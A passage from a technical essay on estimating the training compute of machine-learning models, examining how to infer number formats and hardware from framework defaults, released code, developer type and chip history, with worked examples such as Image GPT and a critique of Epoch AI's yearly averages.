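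FP8 might also never become the default. Nemotron shows that a developer can skip it, and Blackwell and Rubin both run FP4 at twice the speed of FP8. But Rubin makes BF16 much less attractive than FP8, and secretive developers of the largest models have the strongest reason to switch from BF16. DataHub's *All AI Models*, a copy of Epoch AI's database with about 21,000 entries, includes a field for the number format, so anyone could recalculate the yearly shares, though the results would still be limited by what developers disclose.

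For now, Epoch AI assumes the 16-bit peak for runs on the H800 unless the developer reports FP8. This default is reasonable for Hopper chips even if the run used FP8, since the BF16 peak gave nearly the right total for DeepSeek-V3. On Rubin, where the gap between FP8 and BF16 is wider, the same assumption could make the estimate much too low, and readers can't tell from the year of publication which format the developer chose.

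## Inferring the number format from software defaults

Developers write and train neural networks in a framework, a software library such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. Every framework has a default number format, which it uses unless the user changes a setting. When a paper doesn't state the number format, Epoch AI recommends assuming FP32, because most frameworks default to it. This argument also assumes that most researchers keep the default.

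The first premise is true of how current frameworks store numbers, but on many chips they multiply those numbers in TF32 or BF16. The second premise was more plausible in 2018 than in 2022.

### What the frameworks default to

PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX store numbers in FP32 unless the code requests another format. Keras, an interface through which many people use TensorFlow, also defaults to FP32. Its documentation for *config_set_floatx* advises against changing the default to FP16 for training, because the calculations may become unstable. Keras users who want the speed of FP16 have to choose a mixed-precision policy instead. TensorFlow also has an experimental setting that converts some FP32 operations to FP16 on the V100 and later GPUs.

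Hugging Face's Trainer and Lightning, two popular add-ons that run the training loop for PyTorch users, also default to FP32. Trainer users switch to 16 bits with the `fp16` or `bf16` option. Lightning users set the `precision` argument, for example to `bf16-mixed`, as in *Precision Settings*, from the instructions for NequIP, a program that models atoms.

Two older frameworks defaulted to FP64, a format common in scientific computing: Theano, which many researchers used in the early 2010s, and Torch7, the predecessor of PyTorch, according to Torch's *Tensor*. These defaults are a poor guide to the format of GPU runs. Theano's *Using the GPU* advises users to switch to FP32 for GPU work because FP64 is slower. A printout of Theano's settings in *Theano Deep Learning Configuration Attributes* (loretoparisi, 2017) includes a warning that FP64 arrays can't run on the GPU with the software of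 the time. Torch7's standard array type for GPUs was FP32, and Caffe, a framework popular for image networks, also used FP32. Assuming FP64 would make a large difference to an estimate, because the GTX 580, the card used to train AlexNet, peaks at about 0.2 TFLOP/s in FP64, an eighth of its FP32 peak.

### Automatic mixed precision is off by default

Epoch AI's guide makes an exception for PyTorch because it wrongly states that PyTorch has automatically used FP16 on supported hardware since mid-2020. PyTorch 1.6, released on 28 July 2020, added automatic mixed precision (AMP), but PyTorch (2020) announced it as something users can "easily enable". An introduction to AMP published the same day says that most frameworks, including PyTorch, train in FP32 by default (PyTorch, 2020).

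"Automatic" refers to how AMP chooses a format for each operation once a developer has switched it on. It runs linear layers and convolutions in FP16, and keeps FP32 for operations that often need a wider range, such as long sums. To switch it on, the developer adds or changes five lines of code:

- One line creates a gradient scaler, which takes care of loss scaling.
- One line wraps the forward pass in a command called `autocast`.
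- Three lines scale the loss before the backward pass, update the weights and adjust the scaling factor.

Without code that enables mixed precision, an FP32 program on a V100 still multiplies in FP32. Before PyTorch 1.6, users could get mixed precision from Apex, an extension NVIDIA developed in 2018, but they had to enable it there too.

Following the guide's statement would overestimate the compute of a 2021 V100 run that kept the default FP32 format. At the same utilization, using the FP16 peak with tensor cores would give eight times the correct value, and using the ordinary FP16 speed, which Epoch AI prefers, would give twice the correct value.

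### Whether researchers leave the defaults alone

Epoch AI's evidence for the second premise is an informal survey of "a couple of PhD students", most of whom had not tried to optimize their training runs.

Other developers had a good reason to switch from the FP32 default to automatic mixed precision (AMP), since five lines of code could cut a two-week run to one week. According to PyTorch's introduction to AMP, V100s trained various models 1.5 to 5.5 times as fast with AMP as in FP32. After 90 epochs, ResNet-50 reached 77.09% accuracy with AMP and 77.01% in FP32.

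Many developers do seem to have changed the default. In Epoch AI's later count, about half of the models with a known format used 16 bits by around 2020 or 2021, although none of the major frameworks defaulted to a 16-bit format on a GPU. Some of these models' developers used TPUs, but the rest must have changed a setting. By June 2022, PyTorch (2022) was calling mixed precision "essential for training many modern deep learning networks efficiently".

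The count covers notable models, so the premise may still hold for ordinary student projects. The rule also applies only to papers that don't mention a format, and a researcher who never changed the setting has little reason to mention it. The defaults are therefore still useful evidence, provided the estimator knows which format the chip computed in under those defaults.

### When "FP32" meant TF32

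TF32 needs no changes to the code, so a framework can turn it on by default. Starting with version 1.7 in October 2020, PyTorch ran FP32 matrix multiplications and convolutions in TF32 on NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs, which include the A100 and the RTX 3090. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* still lists this as the default in the documentation for version 1.11.

TF32 lacks the precision to store 1.0001 and rounds it to 1. TensorFlow's documentation for *tf.config.experimental.enable_tensor_float_32_execution* shows the effect by multiplying two matrices, each 1,024 numbers wide, one filled with 1.0001 and the other with ones. Each entry of the product should be about 1,024.1, but with TF32 it is 1,024.0.

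PyTorch's developers had relied on NVIDIA's tests, in which a variety of networks trained successfully in TF32. The complaints soon piled up, and PyTorch collected them in a post on its developer forum:

- One user compared an RTX 3090 with an older card, a processor and the numerical library NumPy. The other three agreed, and the RTX 3090's results were "totally different".
- Another multiplied by an identity matrix, which should leave every number unchanged, and got different numbers back.
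- Models in physics and chemistry that had to respect conservation laws or symmetries became much less accurate.
- Several projects turned TF32 off in their code, including NVIDIA's own version of the image generator StyleGAN2-ADA.
- At Meta, teams that analysed performance struggled to explain how supposedly FP32 operations ran faster than the chip's FP32 peak.

The complaints lend some support to the second premise, because these users had not chosen TF32 and some discovered it only when their results looked wrong. PyTorch's developers thought the default worked well for most programs on Ampere, so most users probably kept it, knowingly or not.

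On the A100, the TF32 runs of ResNet-50 and of Lee and colleagues' small GPT-2 model have speeds equal to 118% and 246% of the chip's plain FP32 peak, respectively. A utilization above 100% means the estimator has used the wrong peak, chip-time or operation count.

PyTorch's developers turned TF32 off by default for matrix multiplications in version 1.12, released on 28 June 2022, and warned that the change could cause "a large slowdown" on chips such as the A100. They left it on for convolutions, which had drawn very few complaints. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) still describes these defaults, though it recommends switching TF32 on for matrix multiplications in networks that don't need full FP32 precision.

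The default number format can change an estimate greatly. Suppose a paper reports only that a transformer trained for ten days on eight A100s, and the code contains no precision settings. The training time is 8 × 10 × 86,400 ≈ 6.9 million chip-seconds.

| PyTorch version | Format of the matrix multiplications | Peak in TFLOP/s | Estimate at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 to 1.11 | TF32 | 156 | 4.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
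| 1.12 or later | FP32 | 19.5 | 5.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

The eightfold gap shrinks to a factor of 4.4 with more realistic utilizations. At 30% utilization for TF32, as in the GPT-2 runs, and 54% for FP32, as in the ResNet-50 run on V100s, the estimates are 3.2 × 10²⁰ and 7.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

For a convolutional network, the TF32 peak is right in both rows. From version 1.12 onward, a network that mixes convolutions with matrix multiplications has a peak between the FP32 and TF32 figures. If convolutions account for 80% of the operations and matrix multiplications for 20%, the peak is 1 ÷ (0.8/156 + 0.2/19.5) = 65 TFLOP/s. On the RTX 3090, the version doesn't affect the peak, which is 35.6 TFLOP/s in both FP32 and TF32.

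### FP32 arrays on a TPU

Google's TPUs multiply FP32 arrays in BF16 by default. Wang and Kanwar (2019) explain in *BFloat16* that developers can write a model for the TPU v2 or v3 entirely in FP32. The compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, converts the numbers to BF16 where needed, without any special settings. Google Cloud's *Improve your model's performance with bfloat16* still describes this as the default. It applies in TensorFlow, JAX and PyTorch.

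Declaring BF16 in the code speeds up a TPU only a little. When Google's engineers rewrote most of their reference models to use BF16 explicitly, the models ran 4% to 47% faster, with a geometric mean of 13.9%. The multiplications were probably already in BF16, so the gain would have come mainly from moving and storing fewer bytes. On V100s, by comparison, switching ResNet-50 from FP32 to mixed precision made it 2.9 times as fast.

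A developer who needs more precision can have the TPU combine several BF16 multiplications. Ho (2025), in *Control MXU Floating Point Precision*, illustrates this with decimal numbers. Suppose a chip can multiply only two-digit numbers, and the task is 9.111 × 9.222, which is 84.02 to four digits. Rounding first gives 9.1 × 9.2 = 83.72. Software can instead split the numbers into 9.1 + 0.011 and 9.2 + 0.022 and add three products:

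9.1 × 9.2 + 9.1 × 0.022 + 0.011 × 9.2 = 84.0214

The fourth product, 0.011 × 0.022, is too small to matter, so three passes are enough to roughly double the precision. Splitting each number into three parts and using six passes comes very close to FP32.

Each pass occupies the chip's matrix unit, so estimating the model's operations, rather than the BF16 operations the chip performs, requires dividing the chip's peak throughput by the number of passes. Six passes reduce the TPU v3's peak from 123 to about 20 TFLOP/s. The correction is needed only if the code requests the extra precision, for example by setting JAX's precision to `highest`.

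Authors who report FP32 training on a TPU may not know that the chip multiplied in BF16. *Improved docs for (default) matmul precision* (sanchit-gandhi, 2022) described information about JAX's default on TPUs as "extremely difficult to find". It came from Hugging Face, whose developers kept running into problems with the low precision. If people who port models between frameworks professionally found the default confusing, a paper's "FP32" is weak evidence that the chip multiplied in FP32.

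### Declared and executed formats

In the TF32 and TPU cases, the declared format, which the code assigns to its arrays, can differ from the executed format, in which the chip multiplies them. The hardware method requires the chip's peak throughput for the executed format.

Printing an array's type shows only its declared format. In the PyTorch 1.7 documentation's example for `torch.set_default_dtype`, a new array has the type `torch.float32`, although an A100 would have multiplied it in TF32. Published weights have the same limitation. Wang and Kanwar point out that a model trained on a TPU can keep its parameters in full 32-bit form, so a file of FP32 weights doesn't rule out BF16 multiplication during training.

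The table gives the executed format for arrays declared as FP32, if nobody changes the settings. A dash marks combinations that hardly occur.

| Framework | V100 and older GPUs | A100 and H100 | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theano, Torch7, Caffe | FP32 | – | – |
| TensorFlow 2.4 or later | FP32 | TF32 | BF16 |
| PyTorch before 1.7 | FP32 | – | BF16 |
| PyTorch 1.7 to 1.11 | FP32 | TF32 | BF16 |
| PyTorch 1.12 or later | FP32 | FP32 for matrix multiplications, TF32 for convolutions | BF16 |
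| JAX | FP32 | TF32 | BF16 |

The entry for JAX on the A100 and H100 comes from JAX's current documentation, so it is less certain for older runs. In April 2023, a reply to sanchit-gandhi noted that TF32 was "now" the default on recent NVIDIA GPUs, which implies that it had not always been. The documentation also may not match the software. The change *fix(jax): set default_matmul_precision to tensorfloat32* (njzjz, 2025) set TF32 explicitly in a molecular simulation program because JAX's default on GPUs seemed less precise than documented.

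Other manufacturers have similar defaults. For example, Huawei's Ascend chips running TensorFlow 1.15 convert FP32 convolutions, but not matrix multiplications, to HF32 by default (Ascend, *ENABLE_HF32_EXECUTION*). HF32 has the same range as FP32 but a much shorter mantissa.

A better version of the defaults rule is to assume the format that the framework executes by default on the chip used. For a V100 that is FP32, as in Epoch AI's version. For a TPU it is BF16, and for an A100 it depends on the framework, its version and the type of layer. These defaults also help to interpret a paper that says "we trained in FP32", which may mean only that the researchers left the settings unchanged.

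### Reading the released code

If the developers have published their code, an estimator can often find evidence of the number format there instead of guessing. Epoch AI's labelling script searched for some of the relevant terms, but a person can also follow how the settings interact.

1. **Go back to the code as it was at the time of training.** Repositories keep a dated history of changes, called commits, so an estimator can disregard any that developers made after publication. In Git, the command `git log -S autocast` lists the commits that added or removed the word "autocast".

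2. **Find the framework version.** A line such as `torch==1.10.0` in the list of required software pins the version exactly, while `torch>=1.7` gives only a minimum. With a minimum, the newest release at the time of training is a reasonable guess.

3. **Check for an NVIDIA container, a ready-made software package.** Its version numbers don't match the public releases. NVIDIA's *PyTorch Release 20.06* contains a pre-release of PyTorch 1.6, and the benchmarks in PyTorch's introduction to AMP show that container already running TF32 on the A100. MONAI's *Precision and Accelerating*, a guide for users of a medical-imaging framework, warns that NVIDIA's PyTorch container turns TF32 on for matrix multiplications through an environment variable. This overrides the default of PyTorch 1.12 and later, and nothing in the training code reveals it.

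4. **Search for 16-bit settings.** In PyTorch, the main terms are `autocast`, `GradScaler`, `apex`, `half()` and `bfloat16`. In Keras the term is `mixed_float16`, and in Lightning it is `precision`. `GradScaler`, as a sign of loss scaling, points to FP16. The presence of a term doesn't prove that the run used it. Many programs offer mixed precision as an option that is off by default, so the estimator also needs the launch script or configuration file.

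5. **Search for TF32 settings.** `torch.backends.cuda.matmul.allow_tf32` controls matrix multiplications in PyTorch, while the similar `torch.backends.cudnn.allow_tf32` controls only convolutions. Setting `set_float32_matmul_precision` to "high" also turns on TF32, and newer code may use `fp32_precision`. The equivalent in JAX is `jax_default_matmul_precision`, which a user can set in the code, on the command line or as an environment variable.

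6. **If no setting turns up, use the default** for the framework, version and chip.

7. **Compare the result with an operation count if one is possible.** Dividing the count by the chip-time gives the speed of the run. A speed above the FP32 peak rules out plain FP32. A speed below it proves little, because a poorly optimized TF32 or BF16 run can be that slow.

Suppose a repository for a transformer trained on A100s pins PyTorch 1.9. Its `--amp` option is off by default, and the launch script doesn't turn it on. Two months after the paper came out, a commit switched the script to BF16. The estimator should disregard that commit and use the TF32 peak of 156 TFLOP/s, because PyTorch 1.9 runs FP32 matrix multiplications in TF32 on A100s by default. Relying on the latest code would give a peak of 312 TFLOP/s, and assuming plain FP32 would give 19.5 TFLOP/s.

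## Inferring the number format from the developer and the size of the model

If a paper comes without code, an estimator can still infer the number format from who trained the model and how large it is. Epoch AI's guide recommends assuming the fastest 16-bit format for a big model from a company and the framework's default format for a small academic project.

Developers of large models are more likely to use a faster number format because their models are expensive to train and a speed-up saves them more. Switching formats also takes skill, and the companies that train most large models employ engineers who have it. A PhD student with a short run has less help and would save less time. At the 2.9-fold speed-up measured for ResNet-50, a mixed-precision run of 2,500 V100-days would take 7,250 V100-days in FP32, while a student with a three-day FP32 run on one card would save only about two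 days by switching.

Epoch AI's guide offers little evidence for the rule. Its only evidence about academics is an informal survey of PhD students, who gave answers like "I press the train button and wait". About companies, it says only that big models usually come from them, which doesn't show what number format they used.

Epoch AI's adoption study provides better support, because it found that very large models tended to use new formats first. But this finding concerns compute, not the type of developer, and it doesn't show that most large models used the new format. Suppose that developers release 100 models in a year, five of them trained in a new format, and that four of those five are among the ten largest. Most of the early adopters are then large, but six of the ten largest models still use the old format, so guessing the new format for a large model would be wrong more often than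 right. Size is still a useful clue, since 40% of the ten largest models use the new format, against about 1% of the rest.

### Image GPT by chip-time

Epoch AI's standard example is Image GPT, which OpenAI trained to predict each pixel of an image from the pixels before it. OpenAI's post *Image GPT* says that training the iGPT-L version took "roughly 2500 V100-days". Epoch AI assumed FP16 because the model was large, dated from 2020 and came from a company. Using 30% of the V100's tensor core peak, Epoch AI estimated 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Using 30% of the FP32 peak would give 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP.

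### Image GPT by operation count

*Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (Chen, Radford and colleagues, 2020) gives enough detail to count the operations instead. It describes iGPT-L as a transformer with 1,362 million parameters, 48 layers and a width of 1,536. The researchers trained it for a million steps on batches of 128 images. They shrank each image to 32 × 32 or 48 × 48 pixels and replaced each pixel's three colour values with one of 512 colours, so each pixel became one token.

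(One sentence in a later version of the paper gives the model 1.4 million parameters, which is a misprint. Each transformer layer holds about 12 × width² weights, and 12 × 48 × 1,536² comes to 1.36 billion.)

Attention adds 12 × 48 × 1,536 × T operations per token, where T is the number of tokens in an image.

| | 32 × 32 pixels | 48 × 48 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per image | 1,024 | 2,304 |
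| Tokens in training | 1.31 × 10¹¹ | 2.95 × 10¹¹ |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 1.07 × 10²¹ | 2.41 × 10²¹ |
| Attention | 0.12 × 10²¹ | 0.60 × 10²¹ |
| Total FLOP | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 3.0 × 10²¹ |

Epoch AI's estimate is 6.8 times the total for the smaller images and 2.7 times the total for the larger ones. Both gaps are unusually wide, since the results differed by no more than a factor of 1.7 when Epoch AI applied both methods to a few other models.

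OpenAI's post doesn't specify which image size took 2,500 V100-days, but its comparison with MoCo, a method from Facebook, suggests the images were small. The post says a "similarly performing" MoCo model takes roughly 70 V100-days. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), the MoCo paper, reports about 53 hours on eight GPUs, or 18 GPU-days, for a standard ResNet-50. That network reached 60.6% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, about the same as iGPT-L with small images (60.3%).

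The MoCo researchers also trained a ResNet-50 twice as wide. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the operations, so training it would have taken about 71 GPU-days. Its accuracy should fall between the 60.6% of the standard network and the 68.6% of one four times as wide. iGPT-L with large images scored 65.2%, which is within this range. OpenAI's figures therefore most likely refer to the 48 × 48 version, and the best estimate of its training compute is 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP.

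### What the gap implies

Dividing the totals by 2,500 V100-days gives a speed of 5.5 TFLOP/s per chip for the small images and 13.9 for the large ones.

| V100 peak | TFLOP/s | Estimate at 30% utilization | Utilization if 32 × 32 | Utilization if 48 × 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 15.7 | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 35% | 89% |
| FP16 without tensor cores | 31.4 | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 18% | 44% |
| FP16 with tensor cores | 125 | 8.1 × 10²¹ | 4% | 11% |

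If the figure refers to the large images, Epoch AI was probably right about the format. An FP32 run would have needed 89% of the chips' peak FP32 throughput, and Epoch AI considers more than 75% very unlikely even on a single GPU. If OpenAI also recomputed activations to save memory, the chips would have done up to a third more work than counted, which would put an FP32 run at up to 118% of peak. But if the figure refers to the small images, FP32 at 35% of peak would be far more plausible than tensor cores at 4%.

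A slow run may explain the 11% utilization. Attention over 2,304 tokens reads and writes large matrices, and the language model Pythia-410M reached only 13% of an A100's peak with default software.

Alternatively, the 2,500 V100-days may cover more than one run. Chen and colleagues tried one learning rate after another until the final validation loss began to rise. They then added the validation images back to the training data and trained the model again. If the reported time includes both the best trial run and the final run, the chips ran at 28 TFLOP/s, or 22% of the tensor core peak. In that case, an estimate based on all 2,500 V100-days would be too high even with the correct peak and utilization, because training compute doesn't include trial runs.

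The model may not have run on V100s at all. The paper doesn't mention them. Its first version refers to "1024 TPU cores" and a later one to "2048 TPU cores", so OpenAI may have converted TPU time into V100-days to make the comparison with MoCo easier. In that case, there would be no V100 number format to infer, and the right utilization would depend on how OpenAI did the conversion.

OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to show which explanation is right, but the operation count is the same under all of them. Image GPT is therefore an odd example of guessing a number format.

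### When to assume tensor cores

Epoch AI's guide gives two options for FP16 runs on a V100, which are to use the ordinary FP16 peak or to use the tensor core peak with a lower utilization. The two give very different results for Image GPT. The ordinary peak of 31.4 TFLOP/s at the usual 30–40% utilization gives 2.0 to 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, close to the count of 3.0 × 10²¹. The guide's worked example uses the tensor core peak but lowers the utilization only to 30%, while matching the count would require 11%.

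The ordinary FP16 peak is still not the better default for iGPT-L. The model's width, image lengths and number of colours are all multiples of 8, so its layers suited tensor cores. OpenAI had also used tensor cores before. *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers* (2019), which shares three of its four authors with the Image GPT paper, reports mixed-precision training on V100s and attributes the speed-up to tensor cores.

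The 2019 paper also reports enough to work out a speed. OpenAI trained a 152-million-parameter model for 70 epochs on ImageNet pictures of 64 × 64 pixels, which took seven days on 64 V100s. Each picture has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 colour values, and the model treats each value as a token. With 1.28 million pictures, the count is

6 × 152 × 10⁶ × 1.28 × 10⁶ × 12,288 × 70 ≈ 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP

without the attention term, which is small in this model. That comes to 26 TFLOP/s per chip, or 21% of the tensor core peak. It is also 165% of the FP32 peak, so the count would have ruled out FP32 even if the paper had omitted the format.

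The next table divides the hardware estimate by the operation count for three V100 runs. A value of 1 means that the two agree.

| Run | Ordinary FP16 peak at 30% | Tensor core peak at 30% | Tensor core peak at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 in mixed precision | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Sparse Transformer, 2019 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Image GPT, 48 × 48 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

For a 16-bit run on a V100 with layer sizes that suit the tensor cores, assuming about 20% of the tensor core peak is the best of the three choices. It came within a factor of two for all three runs, but that is a small sample, and the format and scope of the Image GPT run are uncertain.

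The choice of number format matters more when nobody can count the operations. MedBERT was trained for a week on a single V100, and the paper reports neither the number format nor whether tensor cores were used. Epoch AI puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of 4, the ratio between the V100's peak FP16 speeds with and without tensor cores. For such a small run, the developer-and-size rule would suggest FP32, the default format. At the utilizations measured on ResNet-50, a week of training comes to 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in FP32 and 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in mixed precision, three times as much.

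### Large models in FP32

Google's translation model GShard seems to contradict the rule. *GShard* (2020) reports that Google trained a 600-billion-parameter version on 2,048 TPU v3 cores, using FP32 for both weights and activations "to ensure training stability". Google also tried BF16 activations in a trillion-parameter version, but left that version out of the results because of numerical problems.

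GShard shows a weakness in the argument from incentives. A larger model gives its developer more reason to use a fast format, but it can also be harder to keep stable in that format, so engineers may go back to FP32.

GShard probably still fits the rule for the hardware method, because TPUs multiply FP32 arrays in BF16 by default. *ST-MoE* (2022), on a later family of Google models, describes TPUs the same way, and GShard's reported speed is consistent with this. Epoch AI's guide cites a utilization of 39%, which would be 48 TFLOP/s if it refers to the TPU v3's peak of 123 TFLOP/s. Emulating FP32 with six BF16 passes would have limited the chip to about 20 TFLOP/s. Assuming BF16 would therefore probably give the right peak, even though GShard stored its numbers in FP32.

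Google soon found a way to avoid most of the FP32 storage as well. *Switch Transformers* (2021) compares three versions of one mixture-of-experts model. Training diverged when everything was in BF16. When Google kept only the routing step, which picks an expert for each token, in FP32, the model trained as well as the full FP32 version and ran 20% faster. A speedup of only 20% suggests that the full FP32 version was already multiplying in BF16.

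Instability on GPUs could lead developers to change chips instead of returning to FP32. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that early experiments with a 104-billion-parameter model on V100s diverged beyond recovery, probably because of FP16's narrow range. The final 176-billion-parameter model was trained on A100s in BF16 mixed precision. BLOOM came from an open research collaboration, not a company, so its size was a better guide to its number format than its type of developer.

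By 2025, a large language model's developer hardly mattered for inferring its number format. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) describes mixed precision as almost universal for pretraining these models. The paper is less reliable on individual models. It lists GPT-3 among those trained in BF16, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, whose tensor cores don't support BF16, so FP16 is much more likely. Estimators should be wary of taking a model's format from another paper's literature review.

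### Small runs in 16 bits

The academic half of the rule depends on switching formats being difficult, which was already doubtful in 2018. *Mixed-Precision Training for NLP and Speech Recognition with OpenSeq2Seq* (2018) presents an NVIDIA toolkit that lets users turn on mixed precision by changing one setting, `dtype`, to "mixed". The toolkit covered only certain language and speech models, and researchers who wrote their own code had to do more work to switch until PyTorch added automatic mixed precision in 2020.

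Some small projects switched to FP16 early. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018), written mainly by researchers at Facebook, describes a translation model trained in FP16 and compares it with an FP32 version that took about a day to train on eight V100s. The rule gives no clear answer here because the developer was a company, but the run was small enough for a university.

*Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (2020) was partly academic work, by researchers at Facebook and the French public research institute Inria. They trained ResNet-50 networks in mixed precision on 64 V100s. Even their slowest setting needed only about 17 V100-days per 100 epochs, but few university groups could have used 64 V100s at once. The number of chips may be a better sign of a group's engineering support than its affiliation or the total compute.

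Facebook took part in both projects, so neither is a clean test of what academics do on their own. But they show that a short training time is weak evidence for FP32 when the authors work at or with a large company.

A group's other papers are better evidence of its number format than whether it is a company or a university. For Image GPT, the 2019 transformer paper and *Jukebox* (2020) are both stronger evidence of FP16 than OpenAI's being a company. *Jukebox* describes a music generator that OpenAI trained entirely in FP16, including the weights and the optimizer's running averages. Researchers tend to reuse code, and Chen and colleagues took their model code from GPT-2 and their method of setting the initial weights from the 2019 paper. When a paper omits the format, an estimator should therefore look first for a paper from the same group, on the same type of chip and from about the same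 year, and use the developer-and-size rule only if there is none.

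## When the paper does not name the hardware

If a paper doesn't name the chip, the estimator has no peak speed to use in any format. The group's other papers can reveal its usual chip as well as its usual number format. Guessing the wrong chip generation can cause as large an error as guessing the wrong format. In 16 bits, the A100 is 2.5 times as fast as the V100, and the H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100.

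### Authors, sister papers and institutions

The most reliable way to find out is to ask the authors. OpenAI confirmed most of the estimates in its 2018 analysis this way. It assumed 33% utilization unless it had better information, for example from a conversation with an author, which may be why it used 50% for the speech recogniser DeepSpeech2. It also helps to ask authors which number format they used and what they count as one GPU or TPU.

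If the authors don't reply, the next best evidence is another paper by the same group from about the same year. The acknowledgements can help too, since academics often name the cluster they used, and cluster operators usually publish what hardware they have.

The next clue is the institution that trained the model. Epoch AI suggests assuming that Google trained on the TPU generation of the year in question, but it treats such estimates as speculative. The assumption fails before 2017 because Google's researchers were still training on GPUs. Google deployed its first TPU in 2015 only to run finished models (inference), according to a list of TPU generations from the chip-design company Cadence. OpenAI's calculations include three Google projects from that period: Xception on 60 K80s, a translation system on 96 K80s and a search for network designs on 800 K40s.

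For later papers, it is hard to tell which TPU generation was used. The Register's *Meet TPU 3.0* (2018) says that Google generally keeps quiet about one generation until the next is widely deployed. SiliconANGLE's *Google details fourth generation TPUs big AI speed boost* (2020) reports that Google described a fourth generation in July 2020, before customers could rent it. A model in a Google paper from late 2020 might therefore have been trained on the TPU v3, at 123 TFLOP/s per chip, or the v4, at 275.

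For a paper from outside Google, a GPU is a better guess than a TPU. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, a study of 13,921 language-processing papers, found TPUs in only 167 of them.

### The commonest chip of the year

In the same study, the V100 was the most common GPU from 2020 to 2022 and the A100 from 2023 to 2025. Large clusters adopted newer chips sooner, and by mid-2024 the H100 already dominated the supercomputer dataset of Pilz and colleagues. If a 2025 paper doesn't name its chip, the A100 is therefore a reasonable guess for an academic project and the H100 for a large commercial run.

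Using papers that name their chip to fill in the missing ones assumes that both groups used similar hardware. The study gives this assumption some support, because neither industry participation nor collaboration between institutions significantly affected whether a paper named its GPU after controlling for year, conference and topic. The papers that don't name their GPU could still have used older or cheaper cards.

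Guessing the hardware from a paper's publication date tends to pick a chip that is too new. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated the cost of 124 models by reading computing power per dollar off a trend line at each model's publication date. For 48 of them, it also made estimates using the actual NVIDIA GPU, and these were about twice as high on average. Developers buy chips months or years before they publish, and they don't always buy the newest. The comparison is of speed per dollar rather than speed alone, but it suggests choosing the older chip when two seem equally likely.

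### Epoch AI's yearly averages

The weakest substitute is an average over all the chips in use that year. Epoch AI's 2022 guide provides such an average, based on 35 publications. The table lists the guide's peak performance figures in TFLOP/s.

| Year | FP64 | FP32 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.198 | 1.58 | – |
| 2013 | 0.198 | 1.58 | – |
| 2014 | 0.954 | 3.35 | – |
| 2015 | 0.508 | 4.96 | 9.43 |
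| 2016 | 2.81 | 6.83 | – |
| 2017 | 2.26 | 5.82 | 18.7 |
| 2018 | 2.91 | 9.37 | 110 |
| 2019 | 3.89 | 67.9 | 420 |
| 2020 | 7.45 | 58.1 | 420 |
| 2021 | 10.5 | 64.7 | 366 |

The averages draw on thirty-five publications over ten years, or three or four a year, and some seem to reflect a single GPU model. The figures for 2012 and 2013 match the GTX 580, the card used to train AlexNet. The FP16 figure for 2017 matches the PCIe version of the P100.

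The FP16 figures for 2019 and 2020 are probably averages of TPU boards alone. Both are 420 TFLOP/s, exactly the speed that Tom's Hardware reports for Google's third TPU, a board with four chips. GPUs alone can't average that much, because the V100 peaks at 125 TFLOP/s and the A100 at 312, and even one V100 in the sample would have pulled the average below 420. The 2021 figure fits the same explanation, since the mean of one board and one A100 is (420 + 312) ÷ 2 = 366.

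The FP32 column is also wrong in 2019. Its averages of 58 to 68 TFLOP/s are about four times the V100's 15.7 and exceed even the RTX 3090's 35.6. TPU boards may be the cause too, although Google publishes no separate FP32 peak for them. Epoch has since marked the underlying spreadsheet, *Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning*, as deprecated.

The mistake matters when an estimator multiplies a board's speed by a number of GPUs. Suppose a 2020 paper says only that training took five days on eight GPUs, or 3.46 million GPU-seconds. At 30% utilization, the estimates are:

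| Peak used | TFLOP/s | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's FP16 average for 2020 | 420 | 4.4 × 10²⁰ |
| A100, 16-bit | 312 | 3.2 × 10²⁰ |
| V100, FP16 on tensor cores | 125 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Epoch AI's FP32 average for 2020 | 58.1 | 6.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| V100, FP32 | 15.7 | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |

If the GPUs were V100s, using the yearly average makes the estimate 3.4 times too high in FP16 and 3.7 times too high in FP32. Typical projects of the time used far less hardware than the table implies. In the language-processing study, the median 2020 paper reported a 16-bit peak of about 91 TFLOP/s for all its GPUs combined.

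Even a correct average may match no real chip. If half of a year's papers used K80 cards at 8.74 TFLOP/s and half used V100s at 125, the arithmetic mean is 67, which is 7.7 times too high for the K80 papers. The geometric mean is 33, which is off by a factor of 3.8 for both groups. Epoch AI's guide recommends the geometric mean or the most common system, but its 2021 figure looks like an arithmetic mean (the geometric mean of 420 and 312 is 362). For 2019 to 2021, the V100's peak is a better substitute than the table's figures.

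### What counts as one device

A paper can name its hardware and still leave the number of chips unclear. NVIDIA's K80 is one card with two processors, which software lists as two GPUs. *CSV spreadsheets and other material for AI accelerator survey papers* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2019) gives a peak of 8.74 TFLOP/s for the whole card, so each processor has 4.37. OpenAI counted Xception's "60 K80 GPUs" as 60 cards. If the phrase refers to 60 processors, the estimate falls from 5.0 to 2.5 petaflop/s-days. AMD's MI250X creates the same ambiguity because each module has two processors and a combined peak of 383 TFLOP/s.

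TPUs are worse, because authors may count cores, chips or boards.

| Unit | TPU v2, TFLOP/s | TPU v2 memory | TPU v3, TFLOP/s | TPU v3 memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 23 | 8 GB | 61.5 | 16 GB |
| Chip (2 cores) | 46 | 16 GB | 123 | 32 GB |
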